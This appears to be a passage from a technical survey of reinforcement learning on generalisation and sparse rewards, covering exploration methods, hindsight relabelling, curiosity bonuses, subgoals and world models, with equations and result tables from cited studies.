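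$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M}|\mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big]$$

This is called an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. For example, a picture may show everything needed to name an object, but the agent hasn't learned enough to be sure what it is. Its wrong guesses therefore give it useful information, but only if it remembers them.

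Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to a picture showing a shirt and 0.2 to it showing a coat, and it can guess up to 20 times, stopping when it is right. If it always guesses "shirt", it makes four wrong guesses on average, because one time in five the picture shows a coat and all 20 guesses are wrong. An agent that remembers its first guess can switch to "coat" if "shirt" was wrong, so it averages only 0.2 wrong guesses. The best policy without memory chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here it guesses "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, and averages 0.8 wrong guesses.

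The same reasoning can apply to an ambiguous goal. Armstrong and colleagues' agent maximised the average of two candidate rewards, so it was in effect trying to do well under both. In CoinRun, it can often do this by collecting the coin on the way to the end of the level.

### A maze in which a fixed policy loops for ever

Ghosh and colleagues also construct a maze in which a deterministic agent can loop forever. The agent turns left or right at each fork, and after the last fork it either leaves the maze or returns to the start. Only the leftmost path leads out in one version of the maze, and only the rightmost in the other. The agent can always see where it is, but given its training, both versions are equally likely.

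Three forks make eight paths. An agent that always turns left escapes the first version immediately, but in the second it takes the same wrong path forever. Any other fixed path also fails in at least one version. The table shows the number of attempts needed to escape, averaged over both versions.

| Policy | Three forks | Ten forks |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | Never escapes one version | Never escapes one version |
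| Left, with a 10% chance of turning right at each fork | 501 | 5 billion |
| Random at every fork | 8 | 1,024 |
| Random at the first fork, then the same way | 2 | 2 |
| All left, then all right | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last policy needs memory because the agent has to know that the left path has failed. The policy above it doesn't, because the agent's position shows which way it turned at the first fork. That policy is random only where the agent is uncertain and follows a fixed rule everywhere else.

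A general entropy bonus like the one in Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) doesn't target randomness in this way. Suppose the agent picks a side at random, then has a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each later fork. On average, it needs about five attempts to reach the goal with ten forks, and about 68,000 with a hundred. Ghosh and colleagues prove that requiring any fixed minimum of randomness at every fork can remove nearly all of the best memoryless policy's advantage over random play in a deep enough maze. They also identify a special case in which maximum-entropy training does produce the best memoryless policy.

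The best policy under uncertainty may be suboptimal in every possible environment. For example, if one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives −2, an agent that has no memory and doesn't know which is which gets −0.5 on average per pull. It should therefore pull neither, although an agent that knew the environment would always pull the lever that gives 1.

This argument shows that a policy trained to be optimal on a finite set of levels can be a poor choice for new ones, but not how often that happens. The calculation also requires the correct probabilities for all possible environments, which nobody can compute for a game like CoinRun.

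### Randomness in tests on Procgen

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested randomness in practice by training PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games. He then ran the same networks on unseen levels, first sampling each action from the policy's probabilities and then always taking the most probable action. He compared both methods with an agent that pressed buttons at random.

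| Game | Random play | Most probable action | Sampled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 0.60 | 5.93 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 3.57 | 5.72 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 0.45 | 2.88 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 25.79 | 22.89 |

In Miner, the same network performs competently when it samples its actions but worse than chance when it always takes the most probable one. Keshari suggests that an agent taking the most probable action may repeat a failing sequence that a random agent would eventually escape, though he didn't isolate the cause. In Heist, taking the most probable action also scored below random play on the training levels, so unfamiliar levels can't be the whole explanation. In Fruitbot, however, sampling did worse than taking the most probable action. These agents had trained for only eight million steps, about a third of the usual amount, and better-trained policies may depend less on sampling.

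Longer training, with more copies of the game running in parallel, didn't help transfer in Heist. After 25 million steps, the sampled policy scored 6.94 on training levels, well above the 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels it scored 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. Most published comparisons don't report this random baseline. Keshari also examined the code behind earlier work and found that all 11 projects that tested on unseen levels sampled actions when testing their policy-gradient agents. In nine of them, the test code didn't make this choice explicitly.

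### Exploring when the policies disagree

To act randomly only where it is uncertain, an agent needs some measure of its uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues propose LEEP, which trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels. For each action, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four policies assigns, then rescales these values so they add up to one. If one policy gives left a probability of 0.9 and another gives right 0.9, the combined policy chooses each with equal probability. If all four give left the highest probability, so does the combined policy. Training penalizes each policy for differing too much from the combined one.

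LEEP did better than PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained network, while LEEP avoided this decline. But acting randomly is a slow way to search a maze, even if the agent does it only in the right places.

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, replaced the random actions with a policy trained specifically to explore. It maximises state entropy,

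$$\mathcal{H}(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\log d(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the average share of an episode that the agent spends in state $s$. This differs from the action entropy in SAC. An agent that walks steadily from one end of a corridor to the other has high state entropy and no action entropy. If it steps left and right at random, it has the highest possible action entropy but may spend most of the episode near its starting point.

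It isn't practical to count visits to every possible image, so the agent earns a reward based on how different its current state is from earlier ones in the same episode:

$$r_I(s_t) = \log \big\|s_t - s_t^{k\text{-NN}}\big\|$$

Here $s_t^{k\text{-NN}}$ is the $k$-th most similar earlier state, with $k=2$. The comparison uses small, blurred versions of the images to save time. The policy has a memory, which helps it avoid places it has already visited. In Maze, it learned to visit nearly everything and to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal would end the episode.

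This exploratory behaviour transferred much better than reward-seeking behaviour. With 200 training levels, agents trained on the game's reward scored 38.8% lower on unseen levels than on training levels in Maze, and 27.5% lower in Jumper. Agents trained on state entropy scored 1.7% lower in Maze and 8.5% lower in Jumper, measured by their own exploration reward. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that training on a reward leads to one specific route that the agent can memorise, whereas exploring requires more varied behaviour.

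The 1.7% figure may be too favourable. When the researchers compared different values of $k$ in Maze, the gaps ranged from 7.7%, for the value they adopted, to 19.7%. Even the largest is only about half the gap for the reward-trained agent. The two kinds of agent are also scored on different rewards, so the difference between their gaps may not measure exactly how much more easily exploration transfers.

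The full method, ExpGen, combines the exploration policy with ten policies trained separately on the game's reward. At each step, if enough of the ten choose the same action, the agent takes it. The threshold is six in Maze and eight in Heist. Otherwise, the agent follows the exploration policy for a random number of steps to try to reach a place where enough of the ten agree again. Varying the number of steps keeps the agent from moving back and forth between two squares forever.

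The table shows average scores on unseen levels after training on 200 levels. Solving a level of Maze or Heist gives a reward of 10, so ExpGen solved 83% of the mazes and 74% of the Heist levels.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

Directed exploration accounts for much of the gain in Maze. When the researchers kept the ten policies but used random actions whenever the policies disagreed, the score was only 6.2. Training a single policy on a mixture of the two rewards also did worse than ExpGen. In games where the main difficulty is a change in colours or backgrounds, exploration helped less than methods that teach the agent to ignore such changes. Combining ExpGen with IDAAC, one of those methods, gave the best overall results on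 Procgen at the time. However, the researchers chose the agreement threshold separately for each game, and in some games they set it to one. Any single policy's choice then meets the threshold, so the exploration policy has practically no role.

### Using memory to adapt

In theory, the best policy usually needs memory, but adding memory to an ordinary reward-trained agent doesn't necessarily help. In Maze, it raised PPO's training score from 9.1 to 9.5 and changed its test score from 5.6 to 5.4. Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal, so that the agent could see only its own position. After training on 128 mazes, an agent with memory solved 85% of them, but did no better on new mazes than it had before training. It had used its memory to work out which training maze it was in, and a new maze didn't match any of them.

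Later work has tried other ways to teach agents to search. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) trains agents to imitate people who had limited information about the task and therefore had to explore. It tests this on unseen levels of Maze and Heist, and on a real robot that inserts pegs. *Explore-Go*, which explores only during training, had mixed results on Procgen, perhaps because its exploration policy wasn't very good. It may have improved performance in Bigfish, Plunder and Starpilot.

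An agent can also use memory to carry information from one attempt to the next. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) describes an agent that looks up relevant past experience while it acts. After training on recordings from 100 mazes, it had 30 attempts at each of 20 new ones. It was the only method compared that improved over those attempts, but its average reward was 0.4 in the new mazes, compared with 0.65 in the training mazes.

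All these methods assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. A wrong turn in a maze wastes a few steps, but a robot may not be able to undo a wrong movement. Zisselman and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding a second set of networks that estimate how much worse each action is than the agent's usual behaviour, so that the agent could rule out dangerous actions before exploring.

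## Whether relabelled goals, curiosity, subgoals or a world model help

Each of the main remedies for sparse rewards removes a different obstacle. Relabelling failed attempts gives the agent successes to learn from, curiosity leads it to explore unfamiliar places, subgoals break a long task into shorter ones, and a world model lets it practise in simulation. If a remedy works, the obstacle it removes was probably holding the agent back, though most remedies change several things at once, which makes it harder to be sure.

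### Learning from goals reached by accident

A hockey player who misses the net to the right has still learned how to hit a net placed further right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm based on this idea, usually called HER. It works with any off-policy method whose actor and critic receive the goal $g$ as an extra input. The reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal, and 0 once it does.

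The agent first plays an episode in the usual way, and usually fails. The algorithm then stores each transition several times, once with the original goal and again with goals the agent happened to reach:

$$(s_t,\,g,\,a_t,\,r,\,s_{t+1}) \;\longrightarrow\; (s_t,\,g',\,a_t,\,r',\,s_{t+1}), \qquad g' = m(s_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is a state from later in the episode, $m$ gives a goal that this state satisfies, and $r'$ is the reward recalculated for the new goal. The copies are valid because the goal affects what the agent should do, but not how the environment responds to an action.

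Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has $n$ flips to turn a random starting row into a random target. Suppose it starts at 0000 with a target of 1111, and flips the first bit, the third, the third again and the second. It ends at 1100 and receives a reward of −1 for every flip. If the algorithm replaces the target with 1100, the last flip earns a reward of 0, and the critic learns that flipping the second bit was right for that target. From many such examples, a neural network can learn to flip whichever bits differ from the target.

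DQN alone solved this task for up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible settings. With HER, it solved the task for 50 bits, which have about $10^{15}$. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that exploration bonuses would not have helped, because no agent could visit more than a tiny fraction of so many states. HER succeeded because what the agent learned from easy goals helped it reach hard ones.

How much relabelling goals helps depends on the task. On the combination lock, relabelling turns a run that fails at the fourth state into a success at reaching that state. An agent using a table with separate entries for every goal would learn nothing from this about opening the lock. An agent using a neural network might learn that the first three presses are right for any later goal and so return to the fourth state more often, but it would still have to guess the next press.

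The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a point beyond its reach, or pick up a box and move it to a point in the air. DDPG alone solved none of these tasks. With a bonus for rarely visited states it made some progress on sliding, and with HER it solved all three almost perfectly. On the pick-and-place task, half the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper, so HER had help with the hardest part of the search. The researchers later found they could drop this help if some of the targets were on the table.

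HER worked best when it relabelled transitions with goals from later in the same episode, using four or eight relabelled copies of each transition, and worst with goals drawn from the whole of training. The best goals were therefore ones the agent would soon reach, so value had to propagate back over only a few steps. HER shortens the horizon as well as supplying rewards, and these experiments don't show how much each contributes.

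Replacing the sparse reward with one based on distance made performance worse. DDPG, with or without HER, solved none of the tasks with the distance-based rewards tested, and in some runs the arm learned to avoid touching the box.

On a real robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five attempts. It had been trained in simulation with exact box positions, and small errors in the camera's estimates made it fail. After retraining with random errors of about a centimetre added to those positions, it succeeded in all five. HER had made the task learnable, but the policy needed more varied training to work on the real robot.

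### Relabelling with Soft Actor-Critic and contrastive critics

HER also works with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). *Soft Hindsight Experience Replay* (2020) replaced DDPG with a SAC-style learner and reported better results and less variation between random seeds, with the clearest gains when a robotic hand had to manipulate an object. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) found that HER could improve both SAC and TD3 on simulated navigation and pushing tasks, while PPO did poorly on all of them.

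Relabelling has limits even on tasks that suit it. In *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a point had to move to within 0.1 of a target in a $K$-dimensional space, and HER's performance fell drastically as $K$ grew. The paper attributes this to the growing search space, but HER still worked with bit settings, where the space also grows exponentially. The precision required may be another reason, since with 25 dimensions the typical error in each has to be below 0.02 for the total distance to be below 0.1.

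The proportion of relabelled data also matters. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios et al., 2025) added HER to an agent that plans by tree search, like the game-playing program AlphaZero. The agent struggled to learn with too few relabelled samples, while too many made it forget earlier experience and become less stable.

Contrastive methods go a step further and dispense with both the reward and bootstrapping. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the critic is the inner product of two learned vectors, one for the current state and action and one for the goal:

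$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)$$

The training data are pairs in which the agent reached $g$ some time after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the version used by Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, the critic sees a batch of $B$ such pairs and has to match each goal with the state and action that led to it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp f(s_j,a_j,g_i)}$$

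The best possible critic is

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g\,|\,s,a)}{p(g)} + \text{a term that depends only on } g$$

where $p(g|s,a)$ is the discounted probability of being at $g$ later on and $p(g)$ is how common $g$ is in the data. For a given goal, the action with the highest score is therefore the one most likely to lead there.

This approach did best on most tasks in the 2024 comparison, although its success rates on the hardest ones were low even after 50 million steps. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) also found SAC with HER substantially worse than a contrastive method on four tasks where a mistake could end the episode. We would expect these results if bootstrapping limits SAC even when relabelling supplies plenty of rewards. But the methods differ in other ways, and in the offline experiments with cubes and button puzzles, a contrastive method did no better than one that bootstraps.

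### Rewards that relabelling can't use

HER requires a way to tell whether any given state achieves any given goal, and which goal each state achieves. Contrastive methods rely on similar information. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, assumes a known function that extracts the robot's or the object's position from the full state. Such a function is easy to provide if the task is to move a box to a certain place.

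Relabelling is much harder when the reward comes from a program passing its tests. A failed attempt produces a program, but learning to write that faulty program teaches the agent little about writing a correct one. Relabelling also doesn't fit a reward that depends on the whole episode, such as the total energy a robot used, unless the state includes a running total. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) makes relabelling somewhat more flexible by using a set of acceptable states instead of a single one, but success must still depend on which state the agent reaches.

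Relabelling can also bias the data when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose pressing a button leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and each room is the goal half the time. In the original data, the press succeeds half the time when A is the goal. But relabelling each episode with the room the agent reached adds only successes. With one relabelled copy per episode, the press appears to reach A 75% of the time when A is the goal.

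Agents trained this way practise reaching many goals, so they should handle new goals in the same environment well. Receiving the goal as an input also removes some of the ambiguity that misled the CoinRun agent, provided someone can specify the coin's location. However, most of these experiments kept the same layout and dynamics, so they provide little evidence about transfer to new ones.

### Curiosity and the memory of where the agent has been

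Curiosity methods keep the original reward and add a bonus for unfamiliar experience. Random network distillation, or RND, is a simple way to recognise unfamiliar states when the agent sees images and can't count visits. It starts with a network $f$ that has random weights and never changes. A second network $\hat f$ learns to copy its output on the states the agent visits, and the bonus is the remaining error:

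$$r_{\text{int}}(s) = \big\|\hat f(s) - f(s)\big\|^2$$

The error is small for states like those the agent has often seen and tends to be larger for others.

Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, tested RND on a combination lock with four buttons, dead ends and random noise in the observations. On the longer locks, PPO never earned a reward, while PPO with RND eventually succeeded after many episodes. This supports the view that the difficulty was finding the reward. But on Mountain Car, an agent with RND began to earn rewards only after 10,000 episodes, while a plain DQN solved the task in about 1,200.

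Curiosity also failed on a much harder task, stacking eight cubes in a tower. Park, Son and colleagues report that RND and another curiosity method produced no successes in a billion steps. Eight cubes can be arranged in a huge number of ways, and rewarding an agent for finding unfamiliar arrangements does little to favour towers.

Another weakness of a curiosity bonus is that it fades as the agent collects it. If an agent gets halfway along a lock and then spends time elsewhere, the bonus may no longer lead it back. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached and how it reached them. It picks one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. On the lock, it could return to the furthest state and try one button, then the other. To return, it can restore a saved state of the simulator,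 repeat the recorded actions or follow a policy trained for the purpose. Repeating the actions works only if the environment responds the same way each time.

An archive of places in one maze is of little use in the next, and a bonus based on the whole training run has a similar problem. Suppose the bonus is $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of visits to a position in any maze so far. After 10,000 visits, one more lowers the bonus from 0.0100000 to 0.0099995, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer the parts of the current maze it hasn't seen. RND can fail because its copying network generalises so well that the bonus is low everywhere in a new maze. It can also fail when the network generalises badly, because the bonus is then high everywhere in a new maze and the network learns too slowly to lower it for places the agent has already seen in that episode.

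Counting visits within the episode solves this problem. The count starts from zero in each new maze, so a first visit earns 1 and a second earns 0.71, however long the agent has trained. The agent needs some memory of the episode to use this bonus. ExpGen used an exploration reward of this kind, and the resulting behaviour transferred well to new mazes. However, the agent can earn the same bonus in every episode by touring the same easy rooms. A method called Never Give Up therefore multiplies a within-episode bonus by one based on novelty over the whole of training.

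*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) compared Never Give Up with 23 other ways of rewarding exploration. Agents explored without a task while a world model learned from their experience. The researchers then trained a policy for a particular task inside the model. On image-based tasks that build on one another, such as gathering resources and crafting tools in the game Craftax, Never Give Up gave the best results both before and after further practice on the task.

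A simple reward for prediction errors also did very well in Craftax. Many methods that reward wide coverage or distinct skills beat random exploration when the agent controlled a simulated body using joint sensors, but not in Craftax. The best method in Craftax reached 51% of the score of an agent trained directly on the task, while several reached 100% on the body-control tasks.

These results fit the argument for remembering the current episode, but Never Give Up differs from the other methods in several ways, any of which might explain the results. All the agents also learned through a world model, so SAC might benefit less. EDE's results on Procgen are still the clearest evidence that a model-free agent transfers better when it seeks out what it is uncertain about.

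### Subgoals for Soft Actor-Critic

*Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues, 2026) compared SAC with a two-level version on a simulated search-and-rescue task. A drone earns 100 points for reaching its target and loses 50 for a collision, with small penalties for time and energy. In the two-level version, a high-level policy chooses one of four subgoals every 30 steps: explore an area, search a specific location, track an object or return to base. A low-level SAC agent controls the drone and receives a reward at every step for getting closer to the subgoal.

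The simulator took its targets and obstacles from 1,980 images. The agents trained on 1,385 of them, and the final test used 199 others.

| Measure | Hierarchical, training | Flat, training | Hierarchical, test | Flat, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50.9% | 28.7% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Area covered | 20.0% | 9.6% | 7.8% | 12.3% |
| Average steps per episode | 4,253 | 4,803 | 879 | 8,054 |

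The hierarchical agent succeeded more often on both sets of images, but its lead shrank from 22 percentage points to 10 on the test images. The test percentages can't come from one attempt per image, because 79 successes out of 199 would be 39.7% and 80 would be 40.2%. If each agent made only ten attempts, the 10-point difference would be a single success.

Even if the advantage is real, it may not come from the hierarchy. The low-level agent received a frequent reward that the flat agent didn't, and the study didn't include a flat agent with a similar reward. The observations also included the target's position, so the drone didn't really have to search for it.

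Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The hierarchical agent's average return in training was 421,330, which is impossible if it can receive the 100-point reward only once per episode. The agent may have received the reward repeatedly, in which case the reward was less sparse than described. Elashaal and colleagues say the hierarchical agent needed only 0.4 million steps, but 1,000 episodes of 4,253 steps would total about 4.3 million. The study is weak evidence that subgoals help SAC with sparse rewards.

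The cube-stacking experiments are more informative. Park, Son and colleagues start with a contrastive critic and use it to find waypoints between the current state and the goal. The critic represents each state as a point $\psi(s)$ on a sphere and learns a rotation $R$ that stands for one stage of a journey. To decide how many waypoints $K$ to use, the planner looks for the number of stages that best connects the state to the goal:

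$$\ell_K(s,g) = \psi(s)^{\top}R^{K+1}\psi(g)$$

It then spaces the waypoints evenly along the arc between the two points, allowing for the rotation, and aims for the furthest one the policy seems able to reach. It repeats this at regular intervals, so it can use fewer waypoints as the agent nears the goal.

The method, called C-Slerp, learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without demonstrations, intermediate rewards or a sequence of easier goals. With a gripper, it learned to stack five cubes, while all five other methods, including SAC with HER, failed completely. On easier tasks, such as a tower of two cubes, the ordinary contrastive method did about as well.

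Park, Son and colleagues tested whether the waypoints were responsible by trying the eight-cube tower with no waypoints and with several fixed numbers of them. None of these versions made much progress, so the task did need to be broken up, and the number of stages had to suit the remaining distance. The number matters because each stage is too hard when there are too few, and the agent slows down when there are too many.

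In the earlier offline experiments, subgoals helped an agent choose actions even when the data already covered the task. In these online experiments, they also affect where the agent goes and what data it collects. In a further test with a single distant maze goal throughout training, SAC with HER never reached the goal but C-Slerp did, which suggests that this effect on exploration and data collection matters. All the tests took place in simulation with exact state information, and none changed the layout or the dynamics after training.

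### When a model needs exponentially less data

A world model can be trained on every transition, even if the reward is zero. This can help a great deal in some environments. For example, suppose a machine has 20 switches and two buttons, and each switch's next setting depends only on its current setting, one neighbour's setting and the button pressed. The machine has about a million states, so a table of Q-values needs about two million entries. A model that encodes which switches affect each other needs only 160 probabilities, eight for each switch.

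In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) proved that in some environments with this kind of structure, the number of episodes a model-based learner needs grows only polynomially with the horizon, while any model-free learner needs exponentially many. They define a model-free learner as one that has access to each state only through the values its candidate value functions assign to it.

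Henaff proved a similar guarantee for an algorithm that starts with a set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible models and looks for policies on which they make different predictions. Trying such a policy shows that at least one of the models is wrong. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best after at most about

$$\frac{H^5 d^2 |\mathcal{A}|^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\big(|\mathcal{M}||\Pi|\big)$$

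episodes. $H$ is the horizon, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $d$ a measure of complexity. For the machine with the switches, $d$ can't exceed the number of parameters in the model, however many states there are.

Both results depend on the environment having a simple structure that the model can represent but that is hard to exploit with a value function. When states are just entries in a table, Q-learning with a suitable bonus comes close to the best model-based methods. Henaff's guarantee also assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right and that the agent can compute the best plan for any model.

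Perfect planning is a big assumption when rewards are sparse. In Mountain Car and a sparse version of Acrobot, Henaff found that planning was impractical even with a perfect model, because the planner had the same difficulty finding the reward. His practical version therefore used the models only to explore, then trained a DQN on the data they had helped collect. It solved Mountain Car in under 300 episodes. On the noisy combination locks, it found the best reward in most runs. A plain DQN also did well there, though it often needed more data. When small rewards led the agents towards the dead ends, only Henaff's method escaped on the longer locks.

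### A model without a reason to explore

As on the combination lock, a model fitted only to failed attempts contains no reward to plan towards. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, tested how much this matters in practice. Their method adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, and chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big]$$

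The expectation is over episodes simulated by the model, and $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty about the next state, usually estimated from how much the predictions of several networks differ. If $\lambda$ is zero, the agent maximizes the return predicted by the model without accounting for this uncertainty. With a suitable $\lambda$ and some assumptions about the dynamics, the objective never underestimates a policy's true return, so the agent doesn't rule out a good policy for lack of data.

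The bonus can be added to existing methods, which allows fairly direct comparisons. One such method, which trains SAC on a mixture of real and simulated experience, failed on sparse-reward versions of Mountain Car and a cart-and-pole task, but solved both when the bonus rewarded it for exploring. Giving SAC a model was therefore not enough on these tasks.

Dreamer, a leading model-based agent that learns from images, showed a similar pattern. It never earned a reward in Venture, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, but it did when Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus. The bonus made little difference on most of their other image-based tasks. It helped again when they added a penalty for large movements to two control tasks. Plain Dreamer failed on both, probably because it learned about the penalty before it learned that moving could earn rewards.

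In one experiment, a radio-controlled car had to drift into a parking space. In simulation, the model-based learner did equally well with and without the bonus when rewards were frequent. Without the bonus, it did worse as rewards became sparser and failed completely at the sparsest setting. On the real car, the learner without the bonus succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay where it was. With the bonus, it learned the manoeuvre in 20 episodes.

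*Optimistic World Models* (2026) also made DreamerV3 more optimistic, by a different method. Out of a maximum of 1,000, the average score rose from 664 to 747 on a sparse cart-and-pole task, but only from 8.4 to 34.6 on a sparse version of Acrobot, so Acrobot remained largely unsolved.

Recorded data can replace exploration. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game itself. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned entirely inside a world model trained on recordings, which shows how much a good model can help with a distant reward when the recordings include the steps that lead to it.

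### World models in unfamiliar environments

A world model should transfer well if the rules stay the same and only the layout changes. An agent that has learned that walls block its way can use this to plan a route through any maze, while a model-free agent has to recognise a good move directly from the picture. Henaff tested this with mazes that changed in every episode. The agent gained 2 points for reaching the goal, and lost 0.5 for hitting a wall and 0.2 for every other move.

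DQN learned to solve five-by-five mazes after many episodes, but learned nothing useful in larger ones. Two model-based agents did much better, one exploring at random and the other seeking out situations where its models disagreed. The two performed about equally well in the smallest mazes, so their advantage over DQN there came from having a model. As the mazes grew, the agent that explored deliberately did better than the one that explored at random. The experiment used only three random seeds, but it separates the effects of a model and of exploration unusually well.

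Prior knowledge can reduce the experience needed to learn a world model. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write a world model as a computer program, then revise it where its predictions failed. On small grid worlds and puzzles that the agent could only partly see, the method was competitive with DreamerV3 and a version of PPO with memory, which both trained on 330 times as many episodes. They also gave the language model ten recorded attempts, chosen to cover the informative parts of each task, so the method had help with exploration.

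A world model can fail when only the appearance of the environment changes. *VIGOR* (2026) tested two model-based agents with visual distractions they had not seen in training. To make the agents more robust, it trained their models to represent altered images consistently. DreamerV3's average score on a walking task then rose from 796 to 928, but its score on a lifting task fell from 24 to 13. The gain in walking suggests that the original model had learned to depend on irrelevant details of the image.

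If the reward changes instead, an agent may be able to reuse almost everything it has learned. Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026), in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, study agents that train on recorded data without any rewards and then receive a new task as a small set of states labelled with their rewards. The agent describes each state by a list of learned features $\psi(s)$ and looks for weights $z$ such that

$$r(s) \approx \psi(s)^{\top}z$$

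The weights determine which of its many trained policies it uses. Sparse rewards cause trouble even here, because when fewer than 1% of the labels are nonzero, features unrelated to the task can match the few rewards by coincidence. The estimated reward then spreads over much of the environment, and the goal no longer stands out.

Nakshbandi and colleagues reduced this problem by penalising descriptions that use many features at once. Average success on 45 navigation and manipulation tasks rose from 38.0% to 48.4%. The agent did not have to search for the reward on any of these tasks, because the labelled states already showed where it was.
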